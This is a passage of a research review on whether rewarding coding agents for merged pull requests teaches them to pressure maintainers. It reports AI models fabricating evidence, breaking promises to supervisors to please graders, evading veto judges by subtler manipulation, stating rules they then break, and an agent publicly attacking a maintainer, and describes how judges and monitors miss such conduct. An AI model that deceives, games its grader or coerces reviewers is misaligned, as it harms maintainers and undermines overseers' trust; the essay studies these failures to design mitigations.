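The prosecutor mostly lied. The six strategies it used most were belief coercion, misrepresentation, false information, procedural manipulation, authority impersonation and discouragement. Threats and social punishment, the strategies that most resemble MJ Rathbun's attack, were not among them.

Belief coercion increased the most of the coercive strategies, but its definition is broad. A prosecutor uses it by telling the juror what probability to adopt or what verdict to reach. One of the paper's examples is "I urge you to update your belief", which is pushy but unlikely to frighten anyone. Real prosecutors end their speeches by asking for a conviction, and contributors often write that a patch is ready to merge, so an increase in this strategy is weak evidence that a model has learned to bully.

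The classification also accepts appeals to guilt, fear and anger, as well as deadlines imposed to hurry a decision. A message telling a tired maintainer that users are suffering because of him, and that he has until Friday, might therefore pass as aligned. Guilt and urgency are central to social pressure, so the rise of more than 25% leaves out much of what a maintainer would complain about. Those appeals may have become more common during training, or the prosecutor may have replaced them with invented evidence.

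The juror was a poor target for pressure. It was a language model that took part in three exchanges and had no reputation to protect, no other work waiting and no colleagues who might read an accusation against it. Training reinforces only behavior that succeeds, so the prosecutor had little chance to learn that threats work, even if they work well on people. The scarcity of threats in the trials is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would learn from real maintainers.

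The juror was, by contrast, unusually easy to lie to. It was told that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. It had no list to check the claims against and could not call a witness. A maintainer who doubts a benchmark can run it himself, and if he catches an agent inventing results, he can block its account. The fourfold rise in fabrications is therefore probably larger than merge rewards would produce where reviewers check the work. It may be a fair guide to cases where people can't check, such as when a customer has to take a support agent's word that a refund is on its way.

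Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials, and the students agreed with 95% of them. That is reassuring, although people who see a verdict before giving their own tend to agree with it. Experiments with a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern. All three models are far smaller than those companies sell as coding agents. A more capable model would be better at arguing honestly and also at inventing evidence that a juror would believe.

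The most important difference from code review is that the prosecutor could improve only its speech, because the facts of each case were fixed and it couldn't look for another witness. When a reviewer objects to a coding agent's work, the agent can usually fix the bug. If fixing the bug raises the chance of a merge more than reproaching the reviewer does, training may favour the fix.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model could have written more correct programs, but training on a hurried reviewer's standard made it write more convincing ones instead. This is a reason not to assume that a model able to improve its work will do so. But their model could not reply to a reviewer, and the prosecutor had no patch to revise. An experiment that allowed a model to do both, with real people making the decision, would come much closer to settling whether rewarding merges trains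 models to pressure reviewers.

### Learning what the grader wants

These experiments trained models on a particular kind of approval. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what is scoring it and doing whatever that scorer rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a habit. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its output, rewards.

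A model that follows the grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents in which the two conflicted. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that valued finishing the task at any cost. Any difference in the copies' behavior must then have come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership, and its direction showed whether the grader or the leadership had more influence.

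One test gave the model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The researchers ran it on versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, neither of which had received safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

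The same trend appeared with inconsequential preferences, such as whether code should use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices between them changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more easily swayed by whatever it had last read.

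Training a model to cheat seems to make it more inclined to follow its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating versions by 86. An agent that learns to get pull requests merged by improper means might likewise become more inclined to please whatever judges it elsewhere, though the comparison holds only if its training resembles that of the cheating versions.

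Training on more kinds of task may make reward-seeking more likely. In a framework published through Apollo Research in December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a company divides 1,000 training updates equally among ten kinds of task. About 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task, while all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of finding out what the grader wants. If the company spreads the same updates over 100 kinds of task, only about ten can reinforce the trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit.

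*Physics of RL*, an essay that explores the same idea with a simplified mathematical model, finds that reasoning about reward can take over even if a model seldom does it at first, provided training is varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against the starting probability of such reasoning, forms a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in that probability therefore multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

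The evidence for this in real models is limited. vigji didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, so it may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning a model has had. The grader in the o3 experiments was automated, so it couldn't get tired or embarrassed as a person could. Pleasing a grader is closer to sycophancy than to badgering, and a model that reliably gave reviewers what they wanted might be very agreeable to work with.

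An agent's good conduct would depend on what it had learned about reviewers. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. An agent with the same disposition might leave a maintainer alone if it had learned that reminders get pull requests closed, but it would send a fourth reminder if it had learned that the fourth usually works.

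## Whether pressure changes reviewers' decisions

Whether a reward for merges teaches agents to send a fourth reminder depends on how reviewers usually respond to one. Researchers have studied how people decide on agents' pull requests and, separately, what influences people who talk with an AI. The pull request studies below record what accompanied merges, but none applied pressure to some reviewers and not others, so they can't establish whether pressure causes merges.

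### How people decide on agents' pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 closed pull requests, 353 rejected and 364 merged. They drew these from 11,048 that five coding agents had opened in popular projects, after excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Only 35.7% of the rejections followed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% happened for workflow reasons, because the change duplicated another, newer work had replaced it, or the request had gone inactive. The researchers could find no reason for the other 33.1%.

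About two thirds of the rejected requests therefore had no visible fault for an agent to repair, and a reward for merges favours pressure most in such cases. But pressure won't help much if another patch has already fixed the bug, and an agent that isn't told why its request was rejected can ask.

Of the merged pull requests, 79.1% were accepted without any round of feedback, so the agent had little occasion to pressure anyone. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after comments, and in another 7.7% a reviewer fixed the code directly. Peralta and colleagues did not classify tone, so their figures don't distinguish merges that followed a courteous explanation from those that followed a reproach.

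In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) fitted a statistical model to the outcomes of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 71.5% of which were merged. The best predictor of a merge was whether the request had received a review. The researchers suspect that reviewers spend their time on changes that already look promising. If so, a request that was reviewed only because an agent nagged someone would not have the same chance of being merged.

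Persistence alone didn't help much. Requests with more commits (saved revisions) were no more likely to succeed after controlling for reviews and other signals, and adding tests made no clear difference. Agents that overwrote a request's history during review had fewer merges, as did those that proposed larger changes. However, the number of commits measures how much an agent reworked its patch and doesn't include reminders it may have sent without changing the code.

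Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests closely, half of them merged. All 30 merges came after reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent made matching changes. These 60 can't be typical, since Peralta and colleagues found such exchanges before only a small share of merges. None of the ten requests that involved a disagreement about design were merged, nor were the three that conflicted with a rule or policy.

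Thirteen failures are too few to show that pressure is useless against a firm refusal. If pressure had a 4% chance of overturning a refusal, as in the earlier worked example, all thirteen attempts would still fail 59% of the time. The researchers also assigned each request one main cause for its outcome, so they might have counted a refusal that an agent talked a reviewer out of as a successful exchange of feedback.

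Many merges involve no one an agent would need to pressure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews in a set of pull requests the same size as Peralta and colleagues' and from the same public collection, AIDev. It found that 61.4% of the requests had no review and that a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. Other models were the only reviewers of the remaining 23%, and findings about tired or embarrassed people don't apply to models. People who merge without a review are probably often accepting work they asked for. Even a strong effect of pressure on reluctant strangers would therefore hardly change the overall merge rate.

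All three studies draw on one collection, so they don't confirm each other as studies of independent samples would. Nachuma and Zibran downloaded the collection in November 2025, so their copy contains no pull requests from agents released since.

### What reviewers say, and what a job title does

Surveys can reveal reasons that reviewers don't write down. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, using matched questions about human and AI-authored pull requests. Of these practitioners, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-authored ones less. One question was about what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time.

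| Usual response to the doubt | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The remaining respondents, about 5% in each case, said it varied. If these answers reflect what reviewers actually do, an agent has little to gain from urgency. A hurried reviewer has more unresolved doubts, and reviewers who have doubts about an AI author's request most often block it.

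Respondents also put less weight on explanations from AI. When checking difficult logic, 52.6% said they would sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% would trust AI output because it passed tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This attitude limits both pressure and honest persuasion, because reviewers who hold it discount true benchmark reports as well as invented ones.

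*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports on tone and workload, apparently from the same 239 people. Of these, 64.9% would postpone or skip a request if its AI-written description was vague or generic, and 33.9% would do so if the contributor had not answered earlier comments. For a newcomer using AI, 82.4% rated a professional response to first feedback as highly influential, compared with 21.3% for a promise to contribute more or become a maintainer. By these accounts, reviewers reward an agent for answering them, which is a form of persistence, and for answering politely.

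Many respondents sounded tired. Since AI-authored requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen an increase in requests needing review. Of the 128 who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43.0% described strain or frustration at doing work the submitter had skipped. Some said they had become blunter and stopped writing educational comments. Tired reviewers could close requests unread, but they could also merge them unread. The rise in unreviewed merges that Faros AI reported suggests that this happens too.

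People judge their own susceptibility to pressure poorly, and few reviewers would admit in a survey that they give in to nagging. Reviewers may also say they distrust AI without acting on that distrust. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A label gave the code author's rank as junior or very senior, and a message stated whether the author had used AI. The AI notice had no detectable effect on the ratings. However, some engineers may have missed the notice, and it described a person using a tool, not an agent working alone.

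Engineers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when its author had the senior title, and rated the author's competence about 0.18 higher. This is causal evidence that social information unrelated to what code does can affect how experts judge it. But the effect was small, and the engineers left about as many comments either way. Butler and colleagues didn't ask the engineers whether they would merge the code, and an impressive title doesn't make it unpleasant to refuse a merge. The result makes it less plausible that expertise protects reviewers from every influence except the code, but it doesn't show how they respond to shame or repetition.

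### What moves people who talk with an AI

Trials with the public have compared methods of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their own experiences before arguing.

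When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another model to fabricate information made that model less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. In the courtroom experiment, however, inventing facts did help persuade the simulated juror, who couldn't check anything.

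Part of the trial resembled an approval reward. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open models, this raised persuasion of real people by 2.3 points. The selected replies contained more factual claims, but the share that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. The researchers did not measure threats or guilt.

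The loss of accuracy may have shrunk since the 2025 trials, though this evidence comes from one model in one study. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in those trials, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

Merging a pull request is an action, however, and opinions are a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across the strategies tested, a strategy's effect on support for a petition didn't predict its effect on signing. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though they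 still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

Several of the other strategies come close to social pressure. One had people imagine regretting that they had not acted, another stirred moral outrage, and a third led them from shared values to stated intentions and then to an explicit pledge. The third raised signing by 20.6 points. The most effective single strategy was helping people plan when and how they would sign, which puts no pressure on them and raised signing by 21.2 points. A model free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points, the largest effect. Facts alone achieved about two thirds of that.

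None of those conversations threatened anyone with exposure, but an older field experiment without AI did. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer posted different letters to randomly chosen households (*Social pressure and voter turnout*, 2008). A letter about civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. A letter that listed which household members and neighbours had voted before, and promised an updated list after the election, raised it by 8.1 points. Publicity can evidently influence people much more than a reminder of their duty, at least when complying is easy and most people agree on what they ought to do.

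There is less evidence on the effect of repetition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of persuasion slipped into ordinary use of an assistant had little effect. This may be because participants seldom saw the persuasive material, whereas a maintainer who gets a notification every morning would see an agent's requests regularly.

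### From a petition to a pull request

Maintainers should be harder to persuade than the participants in the persuasion trials, who were paid to listen. A maintainer can stop reading and close a request with one click. Maintainers also usually know more about the project than the agent does, and they can run the agent's benchmark themselves. A merged patch may need repairs for years, whereas signing a petition requires almost nothing of the signer afterwards.

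Other differences favour the agent. A reviewer needs far longer to check twenty-five claims in a long description than the agent needs to generate them. Models are also skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 percentage points. It also found that models had an advantage in raising charitable donations when they gave concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. A coding agent with similar skill might win more merges by explaining a good patch well than by reproaching the reviewer.

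In the petition trial, the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A maintainer who likes a patch but hasn't got round to it is in a similar position, so reminders may work well on him. The trial gives less reason to expect success with a maintainer who has refused on principle, since he resembles someone who opposes the petition. If this holds for code, an agent trained on merges would first learn that reminders work in cases where they do little harm, and might then send them to people who had already said no.

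### How pressure helped an attacker take over xz

The best-known case of successful pressure on a maintainer involved accounts that appeared to be human. Lasse Collin had worked largely alone for years to maintain XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In late 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending him patches. From the spring of 2022, other accounts, including Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list that patches were waiting too long and urged Collin to let someone else take over. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby, and mentioned that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role.

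By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the project directly. In February and March 2024 the account published two releases with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. The complaining accounts had almost no other history online, so investigators suspect they belonged to the same operation, though nobody has proved it.

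The complaints may not have caused the handover. Jia Tan had also been doing useful work for months, and an exhausted maintainer might have welcomed a capable helper anyway. Collin's replies show that the complaints reached him at a bad time, and the case shows that pressure can accompany a successful and disastrous attack. But in the terms of the earlier worked example, the attacker revised and pressed at the same time, so how much the complaints added to the effect of the patches is unknown.

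The agent at matplotlib demanded less than the accounts at xz did, but pull request 31132 stayed closed. It applied pressure by suddenly and publicly accusing one member of a team that could cite a written rule. The accounts at xz complained for months to a man who had to decide alone, and they offered him relief from the work that was wearing him out. Two cases can't establish which of these differences mattered, but they suggest that a developer who tested an agent only on well-staffed projects could wrongly conclude that pressure never works.

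The xz operation took whoever ran it more than two years of patient effort. An agent can return to a mailing list every week with almost no effort, and can write under several names if nobody stops it. Once agents can do the waiting, people would therefore probably try the same approach more often than the record of xz suggests.

### Who pays when projects close their doors

Many maintainers have responded by restricting who may contribute. Projects reported adopting this response more often than any other in the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers, and OpenAI's Codex repository accepts no outside code. Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests. In June it added a cap on how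 many pull requests a person without write access can have open, with exemptions for trusted contributors.

Projects mostly adopted these limits because of low-effort contributions and unclear responsibility, so they are not evidence of a backlash against bullying in particular. They still affect what pressure can achieve. At Ghostty, an agent that nobody has vouched for can't get a merge whatever it writes, which removes the incentive to write anything unpleasant about the refusal. Rust's policy lets reviewers close requests that break its rules on AI-generated code "no questions asked", so they needn't give reasons that an agent could attack. The effect of GitHub's cap is harder to predict. Allowing only a few requests at once makes each more valuable, so an agent might prepare it better or nag harder about it.

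Much of the burden falls on people who did nothing wrong. Ghostty's rule also blocks a polite student with a good first patch until someone vouches for her. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared merge rates in 294 projects during 2025 with a statistical forecast of the rates without widespread AI contributions. The rate for people who contributed only once was 18.18% below the forecast. Stricter reviewers or weaker submissions could explain the gap, and the comparison can't separate the two.

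Some projects have withdrawn opportunities from all contributors. The cURL project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its six-year scheme of rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026, after the share of reports that were valid had fallen from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Afroz and colleagues quote a programme mentor who wrote that their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Other projects stopped assigning issues meant for beginners, and so lose future maintainers, the people best placed to relieve the tired ones.

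An agent that provokes such a response may not be penalized for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressuring a maintainer raises the agent's chance of a merge by 0.12, but the bad experience makes him slightly stricter with the next 1,000 contributors, lowering each one's chance of a merge by 0.001. The expected loss is one merge, about eight times the gain. If the agent never returns to that project, none of the loss appears in its reward.

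By contrast, a company whose model writes 30% of those later requests loses 0.3 of a merge to gain 0.12, so it has a commercial reason to keep its agents from pressuring reviewers. But training that scores each pull request separately would still credit the pressuring message with the gain and spread the loss over hundreds of unrelated later attempts. The company would see its merge rate fall at projects whose reviewers had once been friendly, and it could easily blame the quality of its code.

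## Penalties and demonstrations against pressure

A company can reward its agents for merges and still try to stop them from pressuring reviewers. It can forbid pressure in the prompt, show the model examples of good conduct before training, or subtract points whenever a judge finds pressure in a message. Wei and colleagues tested all three methods on the courtroom prosecutors that had learned to invent evidence.

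### Why rules and good examples wore off

The researchers first gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 persuasion strategies and told it not to use the 11 misaligned ones. They also used 200 of the cases to produce demonstrations, keeping only trials in which the auditing model found no misaligned strategy. This left 614 trials by the prosecutor's own model and 614 by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They then trained some prosecutors to imitate one of the two sets. The table shows how much each preparation reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial before reinforcement learning began.

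| Preparation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean trials | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials | 45.1% | 16.4% |

Wei and colleagues then trained these models for 100 steps, rewarding them only for changing the juror's mind, and the models quickly went back to misaligned strategies. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini kept part of their advantage.

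The prosecutors could still state the rules they broke. In one trial, a horse dealer named Harvey was accused of assaulting an attorney, Tawney. Qwen3-4B, as prosecutor, wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid every forbidden strategy, including false claims. It then presented a letter by Tawney's secretary that was not in the evidence, and cited it as a threat Harvey had made, although the letter's text was a warning to Harvey. A coding agent could likewise write in its reasoning that it mustn't shame maintainers and then shame one, so a developer who reads "I will remain respectful" there can infer little about the message that follows.

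### A penalty for each forbidden strategy

Next, the researchers kept the original reward but subtracted 0.3 for each different misaligned strategy the auditor found in a trial. The stubborn juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so three strategies cancelled out the largest possible gain.

After 200 steps, this penalty reduced misaligned strategies by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. For models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%. Imitating their own clean trials made little difference by the end, probably because the models could already produce the honest arguments in those trials.

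In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the penalised Qwen3-4B no longer invented a confession. It based its argument on the clothes under the bed, the defendants' denials and the locked room. After two speeches, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.82.

Overall, though, the penalised models became much less persuasive than those with no penalty. Without demonstrations, training increased their effect on the juror's belief by 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% under the original reward. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. A company shouldn't regret losing the persuasion that came from invented confessions, but Wei and colleagues think the penalised models also explored too few effective honest strategies. A coding agent with the same problem would fail to get some good patches merged.

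The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its set-up suggests some reasons. A prosecutor can drop "you must convict" without weakening the case much, but the stubborn juror demanded proof that many of the old cases lacked, which gave the prosecutor a reason to invent it. The penalty also counted each strategy only once per trial, so a prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent another without further penalty. And the auditor had instructions not to count doubtful claims as fabrications.

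This looks encouraging for maintainers because threats are coercive, but the penalty didn't cover guilt, fear or deadlines, which the classification treats as acceptable. A prosecutor that replaced threats with guilt would have appeared to improve.

The same auditing model set the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the apparent reduction may be misconduct that it missed. The doctoral students who checked its verdicts did see trials by penalised models, but these came from halfway through the models' training. The auditor had detected the strategies that remained, so they persisted for another reason. Either they still brought in more reward than the 0.3 penalty took away, or 200 training steps were too few to remove them.

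Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors to judge whether a claim matched the evidence while they were also learning to persuade. The training examples included real evidence with one detail altered, so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Penalised models used fewer misaligned strategies but showed no clear gain in detection. Detection training probably did little to reduce these strategies because learning to answer "false" to a question about a claim doesn't reduce the reward for making that claim in a speech. Similarly, an agent that can correctly identify threats might still make them.

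### How large the penalty must be

In the earlier worked example, pressing the maintainer while revising the patch added 0.12 to the chance of a merge. Suppose a judge catches a share *d* of the attempts that contain pressure and subtracts *p* from the reward each time. Pressure stops paying only if

p × d > 0.12

If the judge detects 40% of the pressure, the penalty must exceed 0.30. If it detects only 10%, the penalty must exceed 1.20, which is more than the reward for the merge itself.

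A penalty just above the threshold has a delayed effect. At the start of the example, when the agent chooses its four responses equally often, attempts with pressure earn 0.31 on average before any penalty. Attempts without pressure earn 0.15, because the agent gives up in half of them. At 40% detection, pressure would therefore still become more common at first under a penalty between 0.30 and 0.40, although the agent would eventually favor quiet revision.

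Judges also make mistakes in the other direction, and they don't catch every kind of pressure equally well. The following figures are invented.

| Message | Gain in chance of a merge | How often the judge penalises it | Net gain, penalty 0.30 | Net gain, penalty 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to name the maintainer in public | 0.12 | 80% | −0.120 | −0.600 |
| Polite reminder every day | 0.08 | 10% | +0.050 | −0.010 |
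| Reply with a new test result | 0.05 | 6% | +0.032 | −0.004 |

With a penalty of 0.30, training would teach the agent to send daily reminders instead of threats. A penalty of 0.90 would deter the reminders but also the honest reply. Only a penalty between 0.80 and 0.83 would deter the reminders without also deterring the honest reply, and no developer could expect to hit such a narrow range. Improving the judge would widen that range.

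### Pressure that the judge misses

Williams and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in their booking experiment. Before each round of training, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, veto conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The vetoes stopped the assistant from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to veto. A customer who is lied to will eventually discover that he has no hotel room, but one who is talked out of booking may never suspect that the assistant had a reason to discourage him.

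The researchers tried asking the judge a general question about harm, giving it a list of principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5 and veto anything above 2. None of the three methods was clearly best. Vetoes worked less well than the researchers had expected, even though they had given the judges more advantages than originally planned.

Discarding a bad conversation doesn't discourage the behaviour in it, as Cursor found with broken tool calls. Williams and colleagues therefore also used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid, which is closer to a penalty, but this wasn't consistently better either. Wei and colleagues may have had more success because their auditor had a definition of each strategy and a list of the real evidence, so it didn't have to decide what counted as harm.

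A judge that catches the obvious cases may not stop an agent from learning to pressure reviewers. In the therapy setting, the vetoes removed much of the harmful advice from the training data, but the model still learned to give it from borderline conversations that the judge had passed. Similarly, if a judge allows a coding agent's mild reproaches, such as "users have been waiting a while for this", and they help to win merges, training could make the agent more reproachful in general.

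Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training, using two public collections of examples about harmlessness for up to 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour hardly changed, but the models did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. This was worse in one respect, because a company that relied on those tests would have wrongly believed it had fixed the problem.

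A more reliable check is to read what the agent writes in situations like those it trained on, including its messages to the few reviewers most likely to give in. Only the developer can easily do this, because nobody else has the training conversations. A business choosing between coding agents would have to trust the developer or build its own tests with reluctant maintainers.

### Asking a simulated reviewer about pressure

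Judging messages by their effect on the listener would avoid having to list every forbidden tactic. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, developed a method that could be adapted for this. They trained a small model to persuade a larger one, which played the listener. After each exchange, a program copied the conversation, asked yes-or-no questions in the copy, and subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". One question was whether the listener felt more open to the proposal than before. The persuader earned one reward when the answers moved in its favour and another for the final decision.

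With this training, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the questions. All three questions rewarded persuasion. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about "felt pressure" that would lower the reward when a message made the listener feel pressed, but they didn't use one in any experiment.

The idea suits polite badgering, because the listener has read the whole conversation and may feel pressed by a fourth polite reminder.

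But the penalty would be too weak at the paper's settings. If a fourth question, about felt pressure, had the same weight as the others, a change from a certain "no" to a certain "yes" would lower the persuader's reward by 0.125 points. The reward for full acceptance is 4 points higher than for an unresolved conversation. Before rescaling in training, pressure would therefore raise the average reward if it turned more than about 3% of unresolved conversations into full acceptances.

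The method also rewards changes in the answers, which add up over a conversation to the difference between the first answer and the last. An agent could therefore threaten a maintainer, get what it wanted and then soothe him until he no longer felt pressured, without a penalty. MJ Rathbun's apology a day after its attack might have had that effect. Basing the penalty on the highest pressure reached during the conversation would fix this.

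This approach also depends on whether the simulated listener reports pressure when a person would feel it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is only as faithful as the listener's self-reports, and they did not test it on human listeners. In their experiments, 83% of the answers were close to a certain yes or no. If answers about pressure were similarly extreme, an agent could send more reminders for some time before the reported pressure changed. The trained persuader's acceptance rate also ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which model played the listener.

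The listener could also report too much pressure. Some of the simulated listeners had instructions to resist anything that felt like pressure, however good the argument, and one of these might object to an honest warning about a security hole. An agent could also learn to use phrases that lower the reported pressure, such as "no pressure at all", while still sending messages every morning. Before using such a measure, a developer should pay some maintainers to read the same messages, then compare their answers with the listener's.

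### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Penalties affect only behaviour that occurs in training, and no developer will simulate every project, operator and personality file an agent might meet, so good conduct has to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues achieved this most efficiently with training examples that looked nothing like their tests of blackmail and sabotage. In the examples, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a reasonable purpose, while in the tests the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it.

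Training on about 3 million tokens of advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The most important step in producing the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had set out for it. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

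For code review, the examples might show a programmer asking what to do about a rejected patch. The model would explain why a volunteer may refuse work he would have to maintain, what the programmer could reasonably ask the volunteer, and when to move on. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training worked better when an instruction to stop at nothing was paired with a well-behaved answer. A developer could similarly pair "Don't stand down" with a response in which the agent states its case once and accepts the decision.

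These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the effect of the demonstrations in the courtroom experiment wore off. The later rewards probably explain the difference. Anthropic's experiment continued with tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while the prosecutors went on to earn rewards for changing a juror's mind by any means. A company that teaches an agent to respect maintainers and then rewards it for merged pull requests is closer to the courtroom experiment.

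What a model learns from an example can also depend on what it read earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if they had read different documents. An agent that sees examples of contributors accepting a refusal might learn that reviewers' time matters, or only that arguing gets accounts blocked, which wouldn't stop it from pressuring a maintainer who never blocks anyone.

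Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on near-copies of a test improved the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge that searches an agent's written reasoning for plans to pressure someone may therefore find fewer of them, and would do better to score the messages the agent sends.

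In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But the agents could improve their methods only because each fault already had a test that produced a score. To do the same for pressure on reviewers, researchers would first have to decide how to score it.

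### A rubric for messages to reviewers

A judge could ask three questions about every message an agent sends after opening a pull request.

| Question | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message add anything? | A new result, reason, revision or concession, a first question about a refusal, or one follow-up after the project's usual waiting time | 1 point for any other message that repeats the request |
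| Is it about the work? | Criticism of the decision or of the reasons the reviewer gave | 2 points for remarks about his motives, character or private life |
| Does it make refusal costly for him? | True consequences for the software and its users | 4 points for tying a refusal to exposure, a complaint, a crowd or personal blame |

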